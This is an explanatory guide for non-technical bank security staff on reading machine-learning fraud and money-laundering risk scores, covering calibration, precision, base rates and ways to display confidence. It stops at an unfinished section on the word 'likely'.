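# Explaining AI risk scores and confidence levels to non-technical bank security staff

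## What do bank security staff see when an AI system raises an alert?

Banks use software to monitor their customers' payments and accounts. When a payment, customer or event looks suspicious, the software raises an alert, which flags it for a person to review. The alert usually appears as a line in a queue. Opening it shows the details of the payment and the customer, along with a risk score, a number that ranks how suspicious the case is. The score comes from a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past cases which patterns went with crime. Some banks show a word such as "high" or "low" instead of the number, and some add a list of reasons. The reviewer then decides what happens next. They rarely built the model, may never have studied statistics, and have other alerts waiting.

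Banks monitor accounts partly to protect themselves and their customers against theft, and partly to meet a legal duty. Bosma, in *Banks as Security Actors*, describes banks as "gatekeepers" of the financial system, which must monitor accounts for unusual transactions and report possible money laundering or terrorist financing to a state body, the national Financial Intelligence Unit. Banks process so many transactions each day that their analysts depend on software to find the ones worth reviewing.

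How quickly staff must work depends on whether the alert is about fraud or money laundering. Fraud means deceiving somebody for gain. In a payment fraud, the money is about to leave the victim's account, so the bank has very little time to stop it. Money laundering means hiding where criminal money came from. It tends to show up as a pattern over many transactions, and an investigator may have days to look into it.

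### Who receives the alerts

Fraud analysts decide whether to release, hold or block a payment, and customer-service agents answer customers who call to ask why a payment failed. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which profiles a fraud-detection system, counts both groups as the system's everyday users and notes that the analysts need explanations that help them overrule it quickly and correctly.

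Anti-money-laundering investigators work further from the moment of payment. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes their work in detail, based on 23 interviews at one European bank between August 2020 and August 2021. Coordinators, many of them former investigators, receive alerts in batches and give each investigator a list and a deadline. The investigator either closes an alert or passes it to a more advanced team, which may combine several alerts into one case before closing it or reporting it to the authorities.

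Other security staff get alerts that may not involve a payment. First-line monitoring staff see events, such as an employee's account copying files at night, and decide whether to lock the account or wake an engineer. Branch staff may get a warning while the customer is standing at the counter, and have to choose between paying out and asking awkward questions. In a camera room, video software may flag somebody lingering at a cash machine, and the operator decides whether to send a guard.

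### One alert, from payment to decision

The running example is an invented case. At 02:10, a woman who has been a customer for eight years sends £2,400 to a payee she has never paid, from a device the bank has no record of.

The oldest way to catch such a payment is with a rule. According to Swift, the bank-messaging network, automated platforms usually check transactions against supposed patterns of criminal behaviour, known as typologies or red flags, and some also compare a customer's behaviour with her own past. A rule might raise an alert for any payment over £1,000 from a new device to a new payee. A machine-learning model uses the same facts less rigidly. The system turns the payment into a row of measurements (the amount compared with her usual amounts, the hour, how new the device and payee are, her years with the bank), and the model combines them into one number, which for this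 payment is 870 out of 1,000.

The system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* has at most 200 milliseconds to prepare the data, compute the score and produce an explanation, so all this happens before any person could look. Some banks use rules first and then a model. At the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, transactions passed through 70 to 100 rules, and a model then gave the alerts from the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100.

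A bank acts on a score by comparing it with a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert or blocks the payment. Suppose the bank in the example automatically approves payments that score below 700 and blocks those above 950. Scores in between form the review band, which the bank sends to people. The £2,400 payment scored 870, so it waits for an analyst. When the bank compared past scores with outcomes, it found that about 40 in 100 payments scoring around 870 were fraudulent. The payment's calibrated probability of fraud is therefore about 40%, less than half the 87% that a score of 870 out of 1,000 seems to suggest.

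The analyst now looks for evidence to decide the case, such as whether the customer has told the bank about a new phone, whether somebody reset her password an hour ago, or whether other customers have complained about this payee. The analyst can then clear the payment, block it (or hold it and ring the customer), escalate it to a senior colleague, or start the reporting process.

Reporting means writing a suspicious activity report, the formal document a bank uses to tell the authorities what it suspects. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes the traditional practice, in which investigators draft the report by hand, putting the transactions, the customer's details and a written justification into the regulator's required format. In the United States, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) publishes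 the manual that bank examiners follow. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, which covers the Bank Secrecy Act, divides the work into five linked components: the alert or other identification of unusual activity, the management of alerts, the decision whether to report, the filing of the report, and continued monitoring. The FFIEC also has examiners check whether the criteria that filter transactions are reasonable and whether staff review the resulting alerts in time.

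An analyst's decision needs a written reason that somebody else can read later. At the European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, auditors and regulators asked about individual alerts. If an investigator had closed the alert, the file held a written comment, but if the model had closed it, the file held only the score, so an auditor couldn't see why it was closed.

### What each mistake costs

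Suppose the analyst had 100 alerts just like the one at 02:10 and could find out nothing more about them. About 40 would be frauds and 60 would be genuine. Releasing them all would lose 40 × £2,400 = £96,000 if nobody recovered any of the money. Blocking them all would prevent that loss but stop 60 honest payments. Blocking is therefore the cheaper policy if the bank puts the cost of stopping one honest payment below £96,000 ÷ 60 = £1,600, including the calls, the missed rent and the risk that the customer takes her account elsewhere. So a payment that is probably genuine may still deserve a block. A phone call costs far less than either mistake, which is a good argument for having a review band, although a customer whom a fraudster has talked into paying will confirm the payment in good faith.

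Missed crimes and false alerts harm different people. Osterrieder argues in teaching slides that when a system treats missed crime as the only error worth avoiding, innocent customers have their payments blocked and accounts frozen, often with no explanation. False alerts also make it harder to find criminals. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) argues that analysts spend their effort on routine, low-risk alerts while real cases wait in the queue or go unnoticed.

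In money-laundering work, the share of false alerts is far higher than the 60% in the example. Gerlings and Constantiou cite estimates that over 90% of alerts across the sector are false, that roughly 5% of investigations end in a report, and that about a tenth of those reports lead to an investigation by law enforcement. At those rates, 1,000 investigations by banks produce about 50 reports and five law enforcement investigations. These estimates are for rule-based systems, and a bank with a better model should do better. But banks seldom learn what became of their reports. A fraud analyst who releases a bad payment will probably hear from the victim, while a money-laundering investigator who wrongly closes an alert may never find out, and so has little chance to learn from experience when to trust the system.

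### Time and training

A planning assumption gives some idea of the pace. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) plans on 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, and calls both hypothetical. They would give each analyst 18 alerts a day. If an alert took 45 minutes instead, the same six hours would be enough for only eight. The Rwandan calculation also shows how much depends on the system in front of the staff. In one scenario its machine-learning model raises about 255 alerts a day, enough work for a team of 12 to 14. The rules it would replace raise about 533,000, and analysts could only pick among them arbitrarily. Real teams can be small: the money-mule detection system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) sent its alerts to three full-time analysts during its first month in production. (A money mule is somebody whose account criminals use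 to move stolen money.)

This pressure affects judgement as well as output. The literature review *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems* names decision fatigue, the decline in care after making many decisions, as an influence on what analysts decide, along with trust and explanation. It also finds that earlier research mostly studied algorithm performance, detection accuracy or legal compliance in isolation and neglected the people involved.

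Many of those people are beginners. A graduate advertisement on the job board Jobverse asks for somebody to work through alert queues, carry out the first checks on why the system flagged an account, document why each alert is cleared or escalated, and pass harder cases to senior analysts, while meeting productivity targets. None of these tasks calls for a statistician, but the person hired must still work out why the system reacted as it did.

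Accounts differ on how well staff understand the numbers. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a study of Dutch banks and their supervisors, the banks regarded the investigator as the main audience for explanations and as someone trained to work with a model's output. But a capacity planner whom Gerlings and Constantiou interviewed did not know what the scores meant and could not recall any documentation that explained them. The planner was one of the senior people who used the scores to decide which alerts went first. The studies covered different banks, so the accounts need not conflict. The more reassuring account, though, comes from the banks themselves rather than from someone who, like the planner, had to use the scores. Neither study is known to have been repeated.

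More technical detail might not have helped the planner. A developer at the same bank doubted that accuracy figures or the usual performance charts would inform investigators. Investigators reasoned about where a customer lives, which shops she uses and what her habits are, and the model did not have some of that information.

### Trust, reliance and why more trust is the wrong aim

Trust is what a person feels about a system, or reports when asked, while reliance is what the person does with the system's output. Reliance doesn't always match trust. One analyst may think the model is poor but follow it anyway, because disagreeing means writing a paragraph of justification instead of just clicking to agree. Another may think highly of the model and still call every customer to check.

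Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong. Suppose the payment at 02:10 is genuine. The customer bought a new phone last week and told the bank, and there is a note about it in her file. She is paying a builder's deposit before an early flight. An analyst who sees 870 and blocks the payment without opening the file has over-relied on the score. Under-reliance is rejecting the system when it is right. Suppose instead that a thief has her password, but the analyst has dealt with 30 false alarms since midnight and clears this alert like the others.

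A single outcome is poor evidence of whether an analyst made a good decision. When the probability of fraud is 40%, even a careful analyst will sometimes release a fraudulent payment and sometimes block a legitimate one. The pattern over many alerts matters more, as does whether the analyst used the information available at the time.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in the system matches its reliability on the case at hand. An analyst with well-calibrated trust would treat a score of 870 as a serious reason to look into the £2,400 payment, but would expect to find an innocent explanation more often than not. The analyst would also give the score less weight after finding information the model had no access to, such as the note about the phone.

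This is why a bank should want selective trust. In the earlier example of 100 similar alerts, an analyst who trusts the system completely and blocks every payment makes 60 mistakes, while one who dismisses every alert makes 40. If an analyst opens the files and recognises 50 of the 60 genuine payments and 35 of the 40 frauds, the mistakes fall to 15. All of that improvement comes from agreeing with the system on some alerts and disagreeing on others. A campaign to raise trust in all alerts would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and the bank might end up no better off. A high rate of correct answers is not enough either. If nine alerts in ten are false, an investigator who closed every one unread would be right nine times in ten but would never report a launderer.

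In interviews at the European bank, Gerlings and Constantiou found a risk of bias, but no lack of trust, among investigators and planners. One investigator had never looked closely at the numbers, but said of the low, medium and high labels, "This influences me quite a bit." Another thought the score might help some colleagues but might also sway them before they had formed their own judgement. The researchers concluded that a low score encourages little effort and a high score encourages more. That is what the bank wants when the score is right, but a serious case wrongly scored low is the least likely to get the second look it needs. Interviews cannot show how often the labels changed a decision, and measuring that would take an experiment.

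Gerlings and Constantiou saw two possible solutions: remove the score from the investigators' screens, or add an explanation in terms that investigators use. A planner objected to losing the score because it put the alerts most likely to end in a report at the front of the queue. The score was useful for planning but a hazard for the investigators who judged the alerts, which suggests that planners and investigators should perhaps see different screens.

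How well a tool fits the work around it also matters in other expert professions. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, links both failures, over-reliance and outright refusal, to AI that fits poorly into the way experts work. Pyper and Wiese (2026) examined the situation of bank staff in *An Exploratory Study of Sociotechnical Issues for Anti-Money Laundering Workers*, presented at CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers. A workshop at the same conference included *Position Paper* (2026), on explainable AI in financial crime detection. *Position Paper* argues that these systems still produce too many false alerts and offer explanations that don't give staff what they need to act, because designers add the explanation at the end instead of starting from the user's task. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the 02:10 alert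 illustrates the problem. A list of the measurements that raised the score to 870 would tell the analyst that the device and the payee are new, which the payment record already shows. The list may do little to help the analyst decide whether to ring the customer before releasing her money.

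## What does a risk score or a confidence level mean?

The 02:10 payment has a risk score of 870 and a 40% chance of fraud. Both figures are right because they measure different things. An alert screen might show a score, a probability, a percentile or a confidence level, and an "87" without a label could be any of the four. An analyst who confuses them may treat a payment that is probably genuine as almost certainly fraudulent.

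### Four numbers that look alike

| Number on the screen | For the 02:10 payment | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaled score | 870 out of 1,000 | It ranks above a payment that scored 860 and below one that scored 880 |
| Percentile | 99.8 | Only 1 payment in 500 scores as high or higher |
| Probability of fraud | 40% | Of 100 payments like this one, about 40 are fraudulent |
| Confidence level | 60%, with the verdict "legitimate" | Of 100 such verdicts, about 60 are correct |

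The meaning of a scaled score depends on the supplier. The payment company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99. By default, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk, which Stripe blocks. Amazon Fraud Detector, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) closed to new customers in November 2025, ties its payment scores to the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate payments that a system flags. According to AWS's *Model scores*, 900 out of 1,000 corresponds to an estimated false-positive rate of 2%. A bank that set its threshold there should expect to flag about 2 in every 100 legitimate payments; the score does not mean a 90% chance of fraud. The product's account-takeover models also score up to 1,000, but for them 900 corresponds to a "challenge rate" of 0.1%. They give a new account's first event a score of −1, which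 means that the risk is unknown, though an analyst could easily mistake it for a very low risk.

Scores described as "calibrated" can mean different things. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes a calibrated score for security systems where a threshold of 0.5 flags 1 in 1,000 legitimate cases. Someone who knew only that the score was calibrated would probably think 0.5 meant a 50% chance that a case is malicious.

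A percentile compares a payment with other payments. Microsoft's *Score reports* presents this comparison to fraud teams as the percentage of transactions at or above each score. Some payment always ranks highest, so a high percentile doesn't necessarily mean fraud. On a day without any fraud, one payment in 500 would still reach the 99.8th percentile.

A confidence level applies to a particular verdict. If the system gives every payment the more probable verdict, a payment with a 5% probability of fraud is labelled "legitimate" with 95% confidence. Both figures contain the same information, but only the 5% probability of fraud sounds like a reason to investigate. If 2 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent overall, this payment is 25 times as risky as the average, and if it is for £2,400, the expected loss is £120. The 02:10 payment would be labelled "legitimate" with 60% confidence, but the bank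 still raised an alert because its score of 870 is above the threshold of 700. If the screen showed "confidence: 60%" beside a red flag, an analyst could easily read it as a 60% chance of fraud, when the chance is actually 40%.

The probability of fraud is the only one of the four that a bank can weigh against costs, as in the earlier example of 100 similar alerts. Under the rule in *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a bank acts when the probability exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed case. If stopping an honest payment costs the bank £100 and missing a fraud costs £2,400, the cut-off is 100 ÷ 2,500 = 4%. The figures 870 and 99.8 can't be compared with this cut-off because neither is a probability of fraud.

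### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its system flags 80% of the frauds and only 0.5% of the legitimate payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 499 | 99,301 | 99,800 |
| Total | 659 | 99,341 | 100,000 |

Of the 659 alerts, 160 are correct, so the precision is 160 ÷ 659 = 24%, or about one alert in four. The system wrongly flags only a tiny share of honest customers, but there are 499 of them for every fraudster, so false alerts still outnumber true ones.

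The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. AWS's *MetricDataPoint* defines the false-positive rate as the share of all legitimate events that the model wrongly predicts to be fraud, and precision as the share of predicted frauds that really are fraud. A manager who quotes "0.5% false positives" and an analyst who says that three alerts in four are wrong may be describing the same system. Overall accuracy helps neither of them, because a system that never raised an alert would still classify 99.8% of payments correctly.

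The alert is still informative. A flagged payment has a 24% chance of being fraudulent, roughly 120 times the base rate of 0.2%. Among payments the system did not flag, about 1 in 2,500 is fraudulent.

Precision also changes when the amount of fraud changes, even if the system stays the same. With 400 frauds in 100,000 payments, the same detector would raise 320 true alerts and 498 false ones, a precision of 39%. With 50 frauds, it would raise 40 true alerts and about 500 false ones, a precision of 7%. An analyst who learned last year that "about a quarter of these are real" may be relying on an outdated figure.

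Real card data show the same pattern. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, a manuscript awaiting peer review, tested four models on a public set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of which were fraudulent, a base rate of 0.17%. When tuned to a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the models caught between 79% and 83% of the fraud. In the model with the best precision, 19% of flagged payments were fraudulent. Even among the 100 payments that each model scored highest, only about 40 were fraudulent.

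A bank can increase precision by raising the threshold, but it then misses more fraud. Stripe gave rough figures for this trade-off on a page for card issuers that it has since marked as deprecated. A setting that favoured fraud prevention caught 25–30% of fraud with a precision of 10–15%, while one that favoured approving payments caught 10–15% of fraud with a precision of 25–30%. These are the vendor's own figures, which it describes as directional guidance.

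### Checking a score against what happened

A system's risk scores are well calibrated if each probability it gives matches the share of payments with that score that turn out to be fraudulent. For example, about 40 in 100 payments marked 40% should turn out to be fraudulent, and about 5 in 100 of those marked 5%.

Weather forecasters worked on this long before banks did. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that compares 123 forecasts with the weather that followed. On 15 occasions the forecasters gave a 40–49% chance of rain, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. A single day's weather could not have shown that, just as a single fraud or false alarm cannot show that a bank's 40% estimate was wrong.

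To check its scores, the bank in the running example takes 1,000 past payments from its review band, all with known outcomes, and groups them by score. The figures are invented. The fifth column treats the score as if it were a percentage.

| Average score | Payments | Frauds | Observed fraud rate | Score read as a percentage | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 720 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 72% | 67 |
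| 770 | 300 | 36 | 12% | 77% | 65 |
| 820 | 150 | 36 | 24% | 82% | 58 |
| 870 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 87% | 47 |
| 920 | 50 | 32 | 64% | 92% | 28 |

The ranking is good, since the fraud rate climbs with every step. The percentages are hopeless. To sum up such gaps in one figure, researchers commonly use the expected calibration error (ECE), which Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, defines for a two-way decision as

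ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |y_b − c_b|

The sum runs over the score bands. For each band b, n_b is the number of payments in it, y_b the share that proved fraudulent and c_b the average stated probability; N is the number of payments in all the bands together. In words, ECE is the average gap, with a fuller band counting for more. From the table:

ECE = (0.40 × 67) + (0.30 × 65) + (0.15 × 58) + (0.10 × 47) + (0.05 × 28) = 61 points

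Now suppose the bank replaces the raw scores with the observed rates: 5%, 12%, 24%, 40% and 64%. These would match the original 1,000 payments perfectly because they were calculated from them, so the bank tests them on 1,000 new payments, spread over the bands as before. The bands contain 24, 33, 39, 37 and 30 frauds, or rates of 6%, 11%, 26%, 37% and 60%. The gaps are now 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the ECE falls to 1.5 points.

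When a score band contains few payments, its fraud percentage is imprecise. With 32 frauds among 50 payments, the usual margin of error around 64% is about 13 percentage points either way. The 40% at a score of 870 has a margin of about 10 points, so "roughly 30% to 50%" would better describe what the bank knows.

A low ECE can also be misleading. Lane lists seven weaknesses of the measure, two of which matter a great deal in fraud work. First, a system that gave every payment the base rate of 0.2% would have an ECE of about zero, but it would not help an analyst choose which payment to open. Second, because nearly all payments are harmless, ECE can be very low even when the probabilities are badly wrong in relative terms. A system that gives 0.1% when the true probability is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds less than one percentage point to the ECE.

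The same dilution can hide errors in the alerts that staff see. Suppose the 1,000 payments in the table were part of a set of 100,000, and the other 99,000 had accurate probabilities close to zero. The ECE over all 100,000 would be about 0.6 points, even though every probability on the analysts' screens was far too high. A bank that wants to know whether staff can rely on the probabilities they see should therefore calculate the ECE for the review band alone.

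### Repairing the numbers

Repairing calibration means learning a conversion from score to probability, using cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the model. Platt scaling does this with a smooth S-shaped curve. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the formula as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(A × s + B))

where s is the raw score, p the repaired probability, and A and B two numbers that software chooses to fit the outcomes as closely as it can. For the bank's table, A = −0.0171 and B = 15.2 come close to the best fit. The formula then converts 720 to about 5%, 870 to about 42% and 920 to about 63%, all near the rates that the bank observed.

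Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It starts from the observed fraud rates and merges neighbouring groups whose rates are out of order. Suppose 45 of the 150 payments scoring around 820 had been fraudulent (30%), but only 25 of the 100 scoring around 870 (25%). The method would pool them, giving both groups a probability of 70 ÷ 250 = 28%. The resulting graph looks like a staircase, with the same probability for every payment on a step. It can follow shapes that Platt's curve cannot, but the probability jumps suddenly between steps.

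Silva Filho and colleagues show that Platt scaling works well for an underconfident model, whose probabilities are too close to 50%, but poorly for an overconfident one. It would also make probabilities that were already well calibrated less accurate. A bank should therefore check calibration before and after applying it, using new cases each time.

Calibration can make a model's stated probabilities much more accurate without making the model better at telling fraud from honest payments. In *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026), a study of digital banking in Bangladesh, a calibration method called Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.092 to 0.012 on validation data. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for fraud, 0 for none), so lower is better. Platt scaling did not change how the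 model ranked the payments.

A bank that corrects its scores also has to convert its thresholds. On the corrected scale, the example bank's review band of 700 to 950 becomes about 4% to about 74%. If the bank replaced the scores but left the lower limit at "70%", it would lose nearly all its alerts.

### When the training data contain too much fraud

Many fraud models give inflated probabilities because of how developers prepare the training data. Fraud is so rare that a model trained on all payments may not learn to detect it, and the full set of payments can be too large to train on easily. Developers therefore often keep every fraud and randomly discard most of the legitimate payments, which is called undersampling. This makes fraud more common in the training data than in real payments, so the model will generally overestimate the chance of fraud, as Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024)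 explain in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*.

Suppose a developer trains a model on data with five legitimate payments for every fraud, but in real life only one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. The model gives a new payment an 80% probability of fraud, which means that similar payments in the training data included about four frauds for each legitimate one. In real life there are 999 legitimate payments per fraud instead of five, so each legitimate payment in the training data represents about 200. Similar payments in real life would therefore include about four frauds for every 200 legitimate ones, so the actual probability of fraud is about 2% (4 ÷ 204).

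The general rule uses odds, the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud:

corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds of fraud ÷ training odds of fraud)

Here the model's odds are 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, the real odds are 1 ÷ 999 and the training odds are 1 ÷ 5. The corrected odds are 4 × 5 ÷ 999 = 0.020, a probability of 0.020 ÷ 1.020, or 2.0%. Phelps and colleagues credit the undersampling version of this correction to Dal Pozzolo et al. (2015).

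For the same model, the correction turns a stated 50% into 0.5%, 95% into 9% and 99% into 33%. A payment with a real 40% chance of fraud would get a score above 99%. Since the correction never changes the order of the queue, a bank that used the model only for ranking might not notice anything wrong. But an uncorrected score of "80%" misleads an analyst who reads it as the chance of fraud.

The correction is exact only if the model's probabilities were right for the data it trained on. Platt scaling can also correct some of the model's own errors, but Phelps and colleagues prove that its usual form cannot properly correct a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly. Using the logarithm of the model's odds in the formula, instead of its probability, fixes this. For models with more complicated errors, they recommend a more flexible curve on the same logarithm, which performed well in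 their simulations and in a forestry case study.

Some developers create artificial frauds instead of discarding honest payments. SMOTE, a popular method, does this by blending pairs of real frauds. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared the two practices on five public datasets, none of them about payment fraud. The average ECE was 5.2 points without resampling, 6.1 with SMOTE and 18.6 with undersampling. The odds correction does not work after SMOTE, which changes what the frauds look like as well as how many there are. Platt scaling after SMOTE reduced the ECE to 2.1 points, and isotonic regression reduced it to 2.5.

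Undersampling did the most harm on the dataset with one positive case in about 70, where ECE rose from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set that remained, about 50 cases. The evidence for that is weak because the comparison sample of the same size was also artificially balanced, so it could not separate the effect of size from the effect of balance. Whatever the cause, a team that watched only the F1 score would have thought the model had improved, because F1, a common measure of detection quality that combines precision and recall, rose slightly.

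### What can go wrong with a calibrated score

A fraud rate can be correct on average but too low for one group and too high for another. Suppose the 100 payments scored around 870 came from 50 personal customers and 50 businesses, and that 30 of the first group and 10 of the second were fraudulent. The overall rate is 40%, which matches the figure on the screen, but the rate is 60% for personal customers and 20% for businesses. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that shows such differences by plotting two contrasting groups within each score band. The bank needs customer data to draw one, and each split leaves fewer cases for estimating a rate.

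Fraud also changes after the check. Berlin notes that in security work, malicious cases change quickly while legitimate ones stay comparatively stable, so it bases its score only on the false-positive rate. In a test on the same public card data, using payments left out of the calibration, almost exactly 1 in 1,000 legitimate payments scored above 0.5, as intended. The detector caught 83% of fraud at that threshold. These figures imply that about 59% of the payments above it were fraudulent. If fraud became half as common, the same threshold would still flag 1 in 1,000 legitimate payments, but only about 42% of flagged payments would be fraudulent. The score keeps the number of false alerts predictable, which helps with planning shifts, but it doesn't give the analyst the current probability that a flagged payment is fraudulent.

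When only the amount of fraud has changed, the odds correction can update an old probability. If fraud halves, the odds behind a 40% alert fall from 0.67 to 0.33, and the probability drops to 25%. The correction doesn't work for a new kind of fraud. If criminals start persuading customers to send the money themselves from their usual phones, the model may give those payments a 2% probability of fraud when the true figure is 20%, and the bank will find out only after the losses come in.

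Every check described so far depends on knowing which payments were fraudulent, and banks don't always know. Customers may take weeks to notice a fraud. If 40 of the 100 payments scored around 870 are fraudulent but only 30 victims have complained by the end of the month, the bank will count 30% and may wrongly conclude that its 40% estimate was too high. Some victims never complain. In the example of 100,000 payments, the system missed 40 frauds. If the bank heard about only 25 of them, it would calculate the system's recall as 160 ÷ 185 = 86% instead of the true 80%. The bank can also overcount fraud, because a genuine payment that it blocked automatically may stay in its records as a prevented fraud.

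In money-laundering work, most alerts that investigators close count as legitimate, whether or not the activity was. A model trained on those decisions learns what investigators tend to close, and a calibration check against the same decisions measures how well the model agrees with the investigators. The model could get a perfect result on that check even if it and the staff missed the same launderers.

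*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) argues that delayed and selective outcomes of this kind can misrepresent how a system performs in use. Two months with similar scores may call for different policies if the evidence for one is sparse or out of date. Its proposed framework therefore uses scores to suggest where automatic approval or blocking might be safe, but requires enough recent audited cases before the bank automates the decision.

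Auditing means finding out the truth about some cases that the bank would normally leave alone, ideally a random sample from every score band. This takes analysts' time, and letting a few suspicious payments through to see what happens costs money. Stripe does something related. It alters the risk score it reports for a small subset of payments, to measure its models and collect data for later ones, so businesses that use the service occasionally see a score that the model did not produce.

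## How can confidence be shown so that staff read it correctly?

A bank that has calibrated its scores still has to decide what to show on the alert screen. In the running example, about 40 in 100 payments scoring around 870 are fraudulent. The bank could show this to the analyst as a number, a word, a colour or a picture, and an analyst could misread any of them.

### Eight ways to show the same alert

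| Display | The £2,400 payment at 02:10 | What a reader may wrongly infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | Risk score: 870 out of 1,000 | The chance of fraud is 87% |
| Percentage | Chance of fraud: 40% | Fraud is less likely than not, so releasing the payment is safe |
| Natural frequency | 40 of 100 past alerts like this were fraud | The 100 alerts closely resembled this one, when they may have shared only a similar score |
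| Verbal label | High risk | The payment is probably fraudulent |
| Coloured band | Amber | All amber payments are about equally risky |
| Dots | 100 dots, 40 of them filled | The dots are this customer's own payments |
| Range | 30% to 50% of payments like this are fraud | The true rate cannot lie outside the range |
| Set of possible verdicts | Genuine, or stolen login | The two are equally likely and nothing else is possible |

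Staff can misread the percentage even though it is accurate. An analyst who treats anything under 50% as safe would release the payment, although the cut-off in the earlier cost example was only 4%.

The coloured band loses the most information. If the bank shows its whole review band in amber, that one colour covers fraud probabilities from about 4% to about 74%. A payment scoring 949 is amber and one scoring 951 is red, though their risks hardly differ. Using more colours would narrow each band but create more of these sudden changes.

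The range of 30% to 50% is the margin of error from the earlier calibration check, and about 1 in 20 ranges calculated this way will not contain the true rate. The range does not mean that the risk of this payment moves between the two figures.

Showing staff a set of possible verdicts requires a more detailed model. Suppose the model gives the payment a 60% chance of being genuine, a 35% chance of coming from a stolen login and a 5% chance of coming from a customer whom a fraudster has tricked. A bank that wants the list to contain the right verdict 95 times in 100 would print "genuine" and "stolen login". A single verdict would signal a clear case, and all three would mean that the system had ruled nothing out. But the list doesn't show staff that "genuine" is more likely than "stolen login". The 95% is also an average over many alerts, so the right verdict could be missing far more often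 than 5 times in 100 when the customer has been tricked.

### Counts or percentages?

Psychologists use the term natural frequency for a whole-number count that keeps the group it came from in view. Most experiments on natural frequencies ask people to work out a probability from its ingredients. The earlier example of 100,000 payments makes a puzzle of this kind: if the base rate is 0.2% and the system flags 80% of frauds and 0.5% of legitimate payments, what is the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent? With percentages, the solver needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

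(0.002 × 0.80) ÷ (0.002 × 0.80 + 0.998 × 0.005) = 24%

With natural frequencies, the solver only has to divide the 160 correct alerts by the total of 659.

In the best-known early experiments, published by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in 1995, 48% of participants answered correctly with frequencies and 22% with probabilities, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed the advantage. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) puts the averages from that meta-analysis at about 24% correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, so about three people in four still get the wrong answer with frequencies. One reason, reported by Weber,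 Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, is that many of their participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating.

Researchers disagree about why counts help. Some think people learn from cases one at a time, so counts match how memory stores experience. Others think counts help because they show which group is part of which, so anything else that shows this should also help. The evidence on pictures gives the second explanation some support. In the averages that Fenwick and colleagues report, a visual aid raised success from 4% to 26% with probabilities and from 24% to 47% with counts (natural frequencies). Probabilities with a picture therefore worked about as well as counts without one. Plain dots should be enough, since Fenwick and colleagues describe two experiments by Sirota and colleagues in which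 more realistic icons did not improve reasoning.

Professionals also do better with counts, known as natural frequencies, than with probabilities. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students made correct inferences 7% of the time with probabilities and 45% of the time with natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists who estimated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Only 21% got it right from probabilities, but 87% did after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. Some of that gain may have come from the teaching rather than the format.

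Intelligence analysts probably do the work most like reviewing alerts. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes an experiment by Mandel in which brief instruction with natural-frequency trees made analysts' probability estimates more coherent. The same collection includes a finding that experienced business managers gained less from natural frequencies than inexperienced business students did, so experiments on students may overstate the benefit for a bank's senior investigators.

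An alert screen differs from these puzzles because the bank has already done the calculation. A study by Kunzelmann and colleagues, which Fenwick and colleagues review, is closer to this situation. Advanced medical students had to find the right figure in a diagram instead of calculating it. They succeeded 70–73% of the time with probabilities and 80% with natural frequencies. If bank staff are similar, "40 of 100" will be only slightly easier to read than "40%". Counts should help more when staff have to combine several figures, for example to understand why a system that flags only 0.5% of honest payments still produces mostly false alerts.

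If the bank shows counts, it also has to say what it counted. A screen can show "40%" on its own, but "40 of 100" needs a label identifying the 100, such as "100 payments with similar scores, checked last quarter".

### What does "likely" mean?

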